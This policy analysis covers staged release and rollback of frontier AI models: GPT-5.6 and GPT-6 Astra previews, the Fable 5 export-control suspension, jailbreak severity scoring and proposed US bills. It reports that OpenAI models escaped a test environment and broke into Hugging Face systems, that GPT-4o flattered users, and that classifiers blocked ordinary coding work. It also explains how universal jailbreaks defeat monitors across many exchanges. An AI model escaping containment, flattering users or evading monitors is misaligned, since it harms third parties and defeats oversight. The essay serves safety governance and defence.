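OpenAI acknowledged that the government had requested the limited preview, but it also gave its own reason for phasing the release. In its tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI argued that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty justified both stronger safeguards and a phased release. It still objected to the government's role and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because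 it keeps the best tools from users, companies and defenders who need them.

#### What OpenAI tested and what changed

OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. It published two safety reports, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) when the preview began and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) at the public release on July 9. The table compares them.

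| | Preview, June 26 | Public release, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's adequacy judgement | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
| Difficult cybersecurity test cases that the monitor caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Difficult biology test cases that the monitor caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success of OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |
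| Universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute | Not reported | Found in every round of testing |

OpenAI's judgement changed even though the measured performance of its monitor hardly did. The monitor still missed about one in five of the difficult cybersecurity cases that OpenAI had deliberately collected, so the share it misses in ordinary traffic may be quite different.

The more important news in July was about jailbreaks. OpenAI had searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and had blocked the best one before the preview began. The UK institute's testers then found others in every round, often within hours, and some of these jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from its classifiers,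 so attackers would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI did not date the rounds, so it is unclear how many took place during the preview.

OpenAI argues that an attacker would have to evade the safeguards repeatedly, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a monitor independently missed 19.4% of harmful exchanges, its chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in 13 million. A universal jailbreak largely removes this protection, because a trick that hides one request from the monitor will probably hide the next one too. The preview therefore ended without resolving the main doubt about the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model expecting that it could find and fix new jailbreaks quickly.

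OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Comparing the two reports gives some clues to what changed. In July, OpenAI added that it was taking a more conservative approach, and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI also let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

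OpenAI also became more careful in its claims. In June, it explained its cyber policy by saying that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In July, it narrowed the comparison in that passage to autonomous attacks on well-protected targets, although the broader wording remained elsewhere in the report. The UK institute's results may explain the change. Sol had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for the previous model. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them.

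The 20 companies in the preview were in a good position to show how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work, but OpenAI's July account of the safeguards doesn't include a figure for this.

#### Who opened the gate

Neither OpenAI nor the government published a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass before its public release. OpenAI told Axios that the government supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. Under such a condition, the release goes ahead by default unless someone finds a problem, whereas medicines law requires the company to show that its drug deserves approval.

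Accounts also differ on who made the decision. OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration had approved the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

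The official was right that the executive order requires no permission. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department use export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as a requirement. In practice, this created an approval step for which nobody in government accepted responsibility. If the safeguards had failed in August, officials could have said that the company made the decision, and the company could have said that officials had tested the model and raised no objection. OpenAI did at least make its own formal judgement, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group.

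### GPT-6 Astra: a stage of days

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had more dangerous abilities, but the first stage of its release was shorter for most customers. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On September 1, after weeks of delay and testing, OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. On September 3 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

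OpenAI had already judged whether its safeguards were adequate, so the first stage did not have to supply missing evidence for that judgement. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A few days is enough to scan some important code with a new model, but seldom enough to write, test and install repairs, so this stage can have given defenders only a little time.

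OpenAI named no finding that would have delayed the wider launch, either in its September 1 announcement or in the safety overview that accompanied the release. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists corrections and additions throughout September, but OpenAI attributes none of them to the first stage. Customers disliked even the short wait. Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Published criteria for widening access might have helped him, since he could have told customers what OpenAI was waiting for.

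OpenAI released Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions more slowly. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to defenders through Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them with experience.

OpenAI set the clearest gate internally, before the public release. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, before staff could use them. Each model that passed went through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused any internal work that did not meet its new security rules. It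 based the monitoring system for outside customers on the one it had tested internally.

OpenAI itself appears to have decided to release Astra. On August 7, 27 days before the release, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. That timing would fit the 30-day window in the executive order, but OpenAI's August and September announcements do not mention the framework.

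### What a quiet stage shows

The usual argument for widening access is that nothing bad has happened so far. The strength of this argument depends on how many sessions (separate conversations or tasks) people have had with the model.

After *n* sessions without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious incidents is about 3/*n*, by the same calculation used for the Fable 5 bug bounty. This assumes that sessions are independent. After 10,000 sessions without a serious incident, for example, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

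If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 incidents. The real number could also be zero, and a stage without incidents is consistent with both. To lower the upper bound to one incident in 100 million sessions, the developer would need about 300 million sessions without an incident, three times as many as in the public release.

Whether a bound of 3 in 10,000 is low enough depends on the harm. A company might accept that rate for an agent that deletes the wrong file, if the user can restore it, but could not accept it for attacks on hospitals.

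The bound is even weaker because a developer counts only the incidents it notices. If its monitoring caught 80.6% of all incidents, the share that GPT-5.6's monitor caught in the difficult cybersecurity tests, the upper bound would rise to about 3.7 in 10,000, or 37,000 incidents in 100 million sessions.

The sessions are also not independent when they come from a few customers. Ten thousand sessions at 20 companies provide strong evidence about those companies but much weaker evidence about the next thousand companies. The sample size for judging whether a customer will abuse the model is 20. Even if the developer had picked the companies at random and all 20 were honest, as many as 14% of all such companies could still be dishonest.

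OpenAI makes a similar point about its own tests of whether Astra behaves as intended. A week after the release, it added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why trusted users reveal little about attackers

The calculation also assumes that later sessions resemble those in the stage. For misuse, this assumption fails because vetted early users do not resemble attackers, and a larger sample of vetted users would not fix that.

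The rate of successful misuse is roughly the share of users who attempt a serious attack multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Vetting users brings the share of attackers close to zero, so the rate of successful misuse is also close to zero, however bad the safeguards are. A lack of incidents among vetted users therefore provides almost no information about how well the safeguards will work when the developer opens the model to the public and the share of attackers rises.

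Suppose 2,000 people at vetted companies use a model during a stage, and one in a million such people would attempt a serious attack. The chance that the group contains an attacker is about 0.2%. The probability that the stage passes without a successful attack is therefore 99.8% if the safeguards are useless, and 99.998% if they stop 99 attacks out of 100. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after a stage with no successful attack, raise the probability that the safeguards are strong from 50% to only 50.05%. More sessions with the same people would add little evidence.

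Attackers also choose when to act. A criminal who gets into a small preview has a reason to behave well, because the developer is watching closely and can easily identify each user. He can save his jailbreak until millions of people are using the model and his requests are harder to pick out. Other attackers will start only after someone has published a method that works.

A developer could get a more representative sample by drawing its early users at random from the public. If one person in 100,000 would attempt a serious cyberattack, a random million would include about ten attackers. If the safeguards stopped only half of them, there would be about five successful attacks, and the chance of there being none would be below 1%. Seeing no successful attacks would then be good evidence that the safeguards stop more than half of attackers, provided the developer would notice successful attacks.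 The sample would still be imperfect, because attackers who were not selected could buy or steal accounts from people who were.

The drawback is that the developer would learn about its safeguards by exposing real people to real attacks. This may be tolerable for spam or minor fraud, where each attack does little harm and the developer can stop the stage after a few, but not for biological weapons. A developer that protects the public more thoroughly during a stage will learn less about misuse from users' behaviour.

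Trusted users are much more informative about false alarms and about harm that does not require a malicious user. If the safeguards interrupt 500 of 10,000 legitimate sessions, the developer can estimate that the false-alarm rate among similar users is between about 4.6% and 5.4%, assuming the sessions are independent. An AI agent may delete data or exceed its authority while working for an honest employee, so OpenAI's staff were a reasonable group for testing this risk. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of their coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

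The UK institute's testers found the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 by deliberately looking for them, and they could have done this even if none of the 20 companies had received the model. The companies could have used it normally for months without finding any.

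## Post-release commitments and conditions for withdrawal

Public release is the final step in a staged rollout, but evidence about the safeguards continues to emerge afterwards. Testers find new jailbreaks, investigators trace attacks, and competitors release models that change what attackers could do without this one. Unless the developer has committed to rollback conditions, nothing obliges it to reconsider in response whether the safeguards are adequate.

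### What a usable commitment contains

A developer might, for example, publish the following commitment. If an outside tester demonstrates a universal jailbreak that works on a multi-step cyberattack, the head of safeguards has 72 hours to block it or show that the report is wrong. If she does neither in that time, the system automatically sends all cybersecurity requests to the previous model until she has done one or the other.

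This commitment includes a measurable trigger, a time limit, a named decision-maker, the technical means to act and a default outcome if nobody acts, all of which are missing from a promise to respond appropriately to new risks.

A measurable trigger makes it harder for a developer under commercial pressure to argue about whether the condition has been met, but it can still go off by mistake. For example, a developer might run 20 unannounced test attacks a month and promise to restrict the model if its staff notice fewer than 90% of them within a day. If the staff notice 95% of attacks in the long run, chance alone will set off the trigger in about 7.5% of months, which gives a 61% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If their detection rate has fallen to 80%, the test will miss the decline in about 21% of months. With 100 attacks a month, both errors fall to about 1%. A developer that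 can run only the smaller test could respond to one bad result by testing more, and restrict the model if the result is bad again.

Developers' commitments often lack time limits. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to investigate significant jailbreaks "quickly" and notify the government. For the most severe ones, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary fixes immediately "upon confirmation of severity". But Anthropic confirms the severity itself, with no deadline for doing so. A stricter commitment would set a time limit that runs from when Anthropic receives the report.

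That requires a place to send the report. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers often give outsiders no clear way to reach the right team, and that its authors had to approach people they knew. Anthropic has since opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks is still much more closed. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Secrecy about biological weapons also has a safety rationale, but that justifies keeping reports confidential, not making them hard to submit.

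The person who decides whether to withdraw a model needs the authority to act on weekends and a deputy to cover absences. That person should not also be responsible for the product's revenue.

A developer's technical controls determine how quickly and precisely it can act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's controls from training to public release. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping output quickly is most useful when a model is doing harm by itself. When people have found a jailbreak, the developer usually needs a more selective control that can disable one function or block one group of users without affecting the rest.

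The default matters most when people disagree. Most AI models remain accessible until someone decides to stop access, so any delay keeps them available, whereas a European conditional authorisation lapses if the company does not apply to renew it. An automatic shutdown would be risky for a popular AI model, because anyone could threaten the service by submitting a false report. The hypothetical commitment above limits this risk by requiring a demonstration and restricting only cybersecurity requests.

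### Four ways to pull back

A developer can tighten a safeguard, for example by lowering a classifier's cut-off or training it to recognise a new technique. The model stays in service, but the safeguard blocks more legitimate requests. This works if the developer understands the weakness and can fix it without disrupting much else.

The developer can suspend access until it knows more. Suspension suits an unchecked report that might be very serious, because a day or two of testing may settle the question. The longer a suspension lasts, the more it needs a stated condition for ending.

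A developer can return users to an earlier model, which keeps the service running with fewer abilities. The earlier model has a longer record of use but may have older safeguards, so the developer needs to check that known jailbreaks do not work on it. A developer can also use the earlier model only for some requests. From the start, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 whenever a classifier fired.

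Permanent withdrawal makes sense if the developer concludes that it cannot make the safeguards adequate without burdening users too much. It resembles revoking a drug's approval after a failed trial, although an AI company can train a successor and release that instead.

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a simple example of returning to an earlier model. The update, which reached all ChatGPT users by April 25, made the model flatter people excessively, praise bad ideas, and encourage people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 as a stopgap, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later.

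OpenAI could reverse the update easily because anyone could see the fault in an ordinary conversation, the previous version was ready to run, few people wanted to keep the new one, and nobody was trying to exploit the fault. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what would make it reverse the update. Its pre-launch tests had looked good, and it had released the update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Afterwards it promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

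### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 was much harder, because the company and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic released the model to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, to vetted partners. US officials soon learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

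CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, adds that officials had heard of jailbreaks by several other companies. By its account, the government intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees without US citizenship. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

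In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

#### The case for the order

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but officials told the company they had acted because of the bypass. They described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that people would soon jailbreak Fable 5 and access its more dangerous abilities.

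Anthropic's statements gave them grounds for concern. In April the company had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5. The safeguards were the main reason the public could have Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. If they failed, hundreds of millions of people would have access to abilities Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

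A narrow bypass can also be an early sign of a broader one. CNAS notes that, before launch, the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic still maintained on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model. Officials who knew of the institute's work had reason to suspect that more bypasses would follow the Amazon finding.

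#### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic believed that the technique unlocked the model's cyber abilities in only one specific case, and that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak was a reason to recall a commercial product. Anthropic argued that if the government applied that standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted that power to be used through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

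The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of the severity. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, and found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also found that, by all accounts, the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

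Its objection about consistency is also strong. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the model stayed on the market. GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than Fable 5, so a jailbreak of it was less dangerous. But a universal jailbreak of one model and a narrow bypass of another are hard to compare without a common measure, and the government had not published one.

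#### A remedy that did not fit the risk

Even if the bypass had been severe, the order was a strange response. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access. Export controls make sense against foreign spies, but anyone who knew the bypass could use it. The order protected the public from American attackers only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and so could not apply it selectively.

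Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish". He could not tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or taking national security to an extreme, and pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been publicly disputing military uses of its models since February, so the suspicion of punishment was understandable, though no public evidence proves it. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the order might drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories.

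Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that if they do, companies need to know what standard they must meet. CNAS accepts that the government may need to act, but wants it to build a permanent process first. Under its proposal, CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk.

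That comparison with other models would have addressed the main factual dispute and could probably have been done in a few days, so a suspension of two or three days would have been a reasonable precaution. It is much harder to justify leaving the model offline for more than two weeks over a technique that gave attackers almost nothing new, unless the government had other evidence it has not released.

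#### The return of both models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first relaxed the controls on June 26, in a letter to Anthropic that cited "significant progress" and allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 remained under the controls.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It relies on vetting its users, and a way round Fable 5's classifiers gives those users nothing they do not already have. The permission covered only a set of US organisations, so defenders in other countries had to wait longer.

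The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. They did not specify how they would judge this, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the restrictions. A good rollback condition would include criteria for ending a suspension as well as for starting one.

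In response, Anthropic tightened a safeguard by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to about 10%. In practice the attempts are not independent, and monitoring may catch someone who makes a hundred of them. The blocking rate also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a variation might get through more often.

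The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Some users soon complained that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The new classifier targeted cybersecurity, so it does not obviously explain the biology complaints. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers rated highly the safeguards it had treated as inadequate on June 12. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives independent results from late July. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or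 cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The government's intervention therefore left much weaker safeguards elsewhere in the market. The results do not show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on the day of the order, because FAR.AI published them four weeks after Anthropic added the new classifier.

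### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to give each flaw a number for its severity, which helps companies decide what to repair first. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and outlined it on the day the government lifted the controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

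Anthropic published a fuller draft in early July. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill in using AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

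The scores are added to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they cannot lower it.

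#### A hypothetical finding

Suppose a specialist spends four months developing a jailbreak that makes a public model find a rare type of flaw in the software that controls water pumps. No other available model can find such flaws, and the results speed up even expert hackers, so the capability gain is high. The breadth is low, because the technique works on several programs but only for this type of flaw. Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries, so the ease of weaponisation is also low. The specialist reports it confidentially and tells nobody else, so discoverability is zero.

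One high score and three low ones give a total far below the maximum, even though one of the flaws might let an attacker cut off water to several cities. The draft allows assessors to raise the level for a single output this serious, and they should do so here. Adding the scores together can underrate a jailbreak that is very dangerous in the hands of one capable group, and only the assessors' judgement corrects this.

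A month later, someone posts the technique online. The discoverability score rises to its maximum, and the developer should act much faster, even though the model has not changed. If a rival then releases a model that finds the same flaws for any user, the capability gain drops to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

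#### How useful the score would be

The rule about capability gain is sensible, since blocking something that attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model are rated less severe, and each developer has less reason to fix them. The rating also depends on how assessors treat savings in effort. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, so a model that finds a known type of flaw in a minute instead of a week should not score zero.

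According to Anthropic's account of its tests, the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would have provided no capability gain and would have scored CJS-0. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that gives its own most damaging incident such a low score. The scale may still be right, but its scores would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned them.

CNAS proposes a similar score, but with CAISI and the National Security Agency as the assessors. They would judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is and how widely people could obtain the technique. They would also judge what CNAS calls depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is of little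 use in an attack that takes hundreds of steps. CNAS also links the score to responses that range from patching the jailbreak, to admitting only users with a verified identity, to cutting off public access.

A wider industry body has since taken up the idea from Anthropic's group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating. The rating, which is still a proposal, would reflect capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

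A score could serve as a measurable trigger for rollback, but the July draft does not set a deadline for each level. A developer could add one by promising, for example, to fix any CJS-3 jailbreak within a week or suspend the affected function. An outside assessor could settle disputes about the jailbreak's level during that week.

### Records that make a trigger detectable

Some triggers come from testers, but others depend on what real users do, so a developer needs a way to detect misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule helps by letting the company search stored conversations when somebody reports a new jailbreak, to see whether anyone has already used it. The company can then close any accounts involved and warn any victims. If it finds no use, it has better grounds for leaving the model in service while it builds a fix.

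Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. Keeping them for a year would help with attacks that are discovered late, but it would also expose more private data to theft, including the security weaknesses of every company that had used the model to examine its own code.

Many businesses object even to 30-day retention, because their contracts or legal duties forbid suppliers to keep their data. Before the 30-day rule, some had zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing after answering. *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Mythos models, but Anthropic is introducing another option for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, where automated monitoring checks them. Until the system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention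 can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

This temporary exception creates a gap in the records where the model is least restricted. Anthropic has vetted these customers, but without stored conversations it may be unable to find out later what a dishonest employee or an intruder did. The new system should reduce the gap, since records will exist again. It will probably work better against a customer's rogue employee than against a dishonest customer, who controls the computers that hold the evidence. To address this, the customer could agree in advance to preserve its records and give an independent investigator access whenever the monitoring raises an alarm.

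### Who could order a withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government used export law to take a model off the market because it had no law designed for the purpose. Compliance with the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier was voluntary. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let the government block dangerous advanced models, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models.

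| Bill | Who could stop a model, and how | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The commerce secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders to halt | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | The government would have to approve an advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

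A regulator with the power to block a release does not necessarily have the power to end one. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. A licence is useful after release only if the regulator can suspend or revoke it when new evidence appears. Otherwise, the government could do little about jailbreaks found after its initial review.

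An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act allowed the secretary to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. But without binding safety standards, a company might not know what finding would lead to a suspension, and could face a negotiation like Anthropic's in June.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full rollback condition. It specifies who decides, requires models to meet standards set by the government, and puts evaluators where they can see the evidence. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which gives them a financial reason to pull back before they are ordered to. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the law took effect, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. For much of that time, the government could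 stop models without having the new standards to guide its decisions. Use of the emergency power might then resemble the June order, though with a clearer legal basis and without relying on nationality.

All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could set stricter conditions. They give the power to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business as well as regulating exports. That could make the department reluctant to stop a successful American product, though the Fable 5 case suggests it can also act against one very quickly.

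Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Auditors cannot withdraw a model, but they could check whether a company's rollback conditions have been met. Outsiders currently have to take the company's word for this.

### What cannot be undone

Withdrawing a model stops future use through the developer's own service. It works best for a hosted model that people have used for only a few days, as with Fable 5 in June.

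Withdrawal does not work on published weights. If a developer finds a universal jailbreak in an open-weight model, it can release a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. The attacker can also remove the model's refusal training without needing a jailbreak. The developer can apply a rollback condition only to its next model. The decision to publish weights therefore has to rest on a prior judgement of whether the safeguards are adequate, with a generous allowance for attacks not yet invented.

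Withdrawing a model does not take back what people have already learned from it. Someone who used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. The developer can still limit the damage by searching its records for what the model revealed and telling the bank. With software this may be enough, because the knowledge is worthless once the bank repairs the flaw. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon stays useful to an attacker for years, because nobody can repair the human body's vulnerabilities the way a bank can repair its software. A developer should therefore set lower triggers for withdrawal in biology than in cybersecurity, and act on signs of a weakness in its safeguards before anyone has shown that the weakness can be exploited from start to finish.

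Users come to depend on a model more slowly. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in June that Fable 5 might be running inside their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents even if they hadn't chosen it, because some products switch to the newest model automatically. Replacing it was not always simple, since a business might first have to validate another model or check its promises to customers. Those companies had relied on Fable 5 for three days at most. After a year of reliance, suddenly withdrawing a model could interrupt a hospital's records or a bank's fraud checks, and might do more harm than leaving a moderate weakness in place.

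People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The protests show the pressure a company would face if it withdrew a popular model for reasons its users could not see, although OpenAI had not replaced GPT-4o because of a dangerous fault.

As customers come to depend on a model, the developer's threat to withdraw it becomes less credible, and the developer has more reason to decide that its conditions for withdrawal have not been met. It can slow both changes by keeping the previous model running and requiring business customers to test switching to it, say twice a year. It can also build controls that disable only the dangerous functions. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes would lose nothing if the developer turned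 off the model's ability to write software exploits.

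## When provisional release is better than waiting

A provisional release exposes people to some risk before the developer knows whether its safeguards are adequate. Waiting avoids that risk but gives up the model's benefits for a time, and it helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. Decision theorists compare the two by asking how much new evidence would be worth and how free the developer would still be to act on it.

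### Information and irreversibility

Suppose that releasing a model to everyone brings society a net gain of 10 units per period if the safeguards are adequate and a net loss of 100 if they are not. The units could be billions of dollars or any other measure that applies to both benefit and harm. A developer that must decide today and can't expect to learn more should release the model only if the chance of inadequate safeguards is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, because at 1 in 11 the expected gain equals the expected loss.

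The value of information is how much better the developer can expect to do with it than without it. Evidence has value in this sense only if it might change the decision. Say the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is 20%, and a test would detect the problem half the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls by nearly half, to about 11%, which is still too high for release. The developer would withhold the model whatever the test showed, so the test has no value for this decision.

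Information is worth more when a decision cannot be undone. In the classic analysis, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They found an extra reason to wait, now called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

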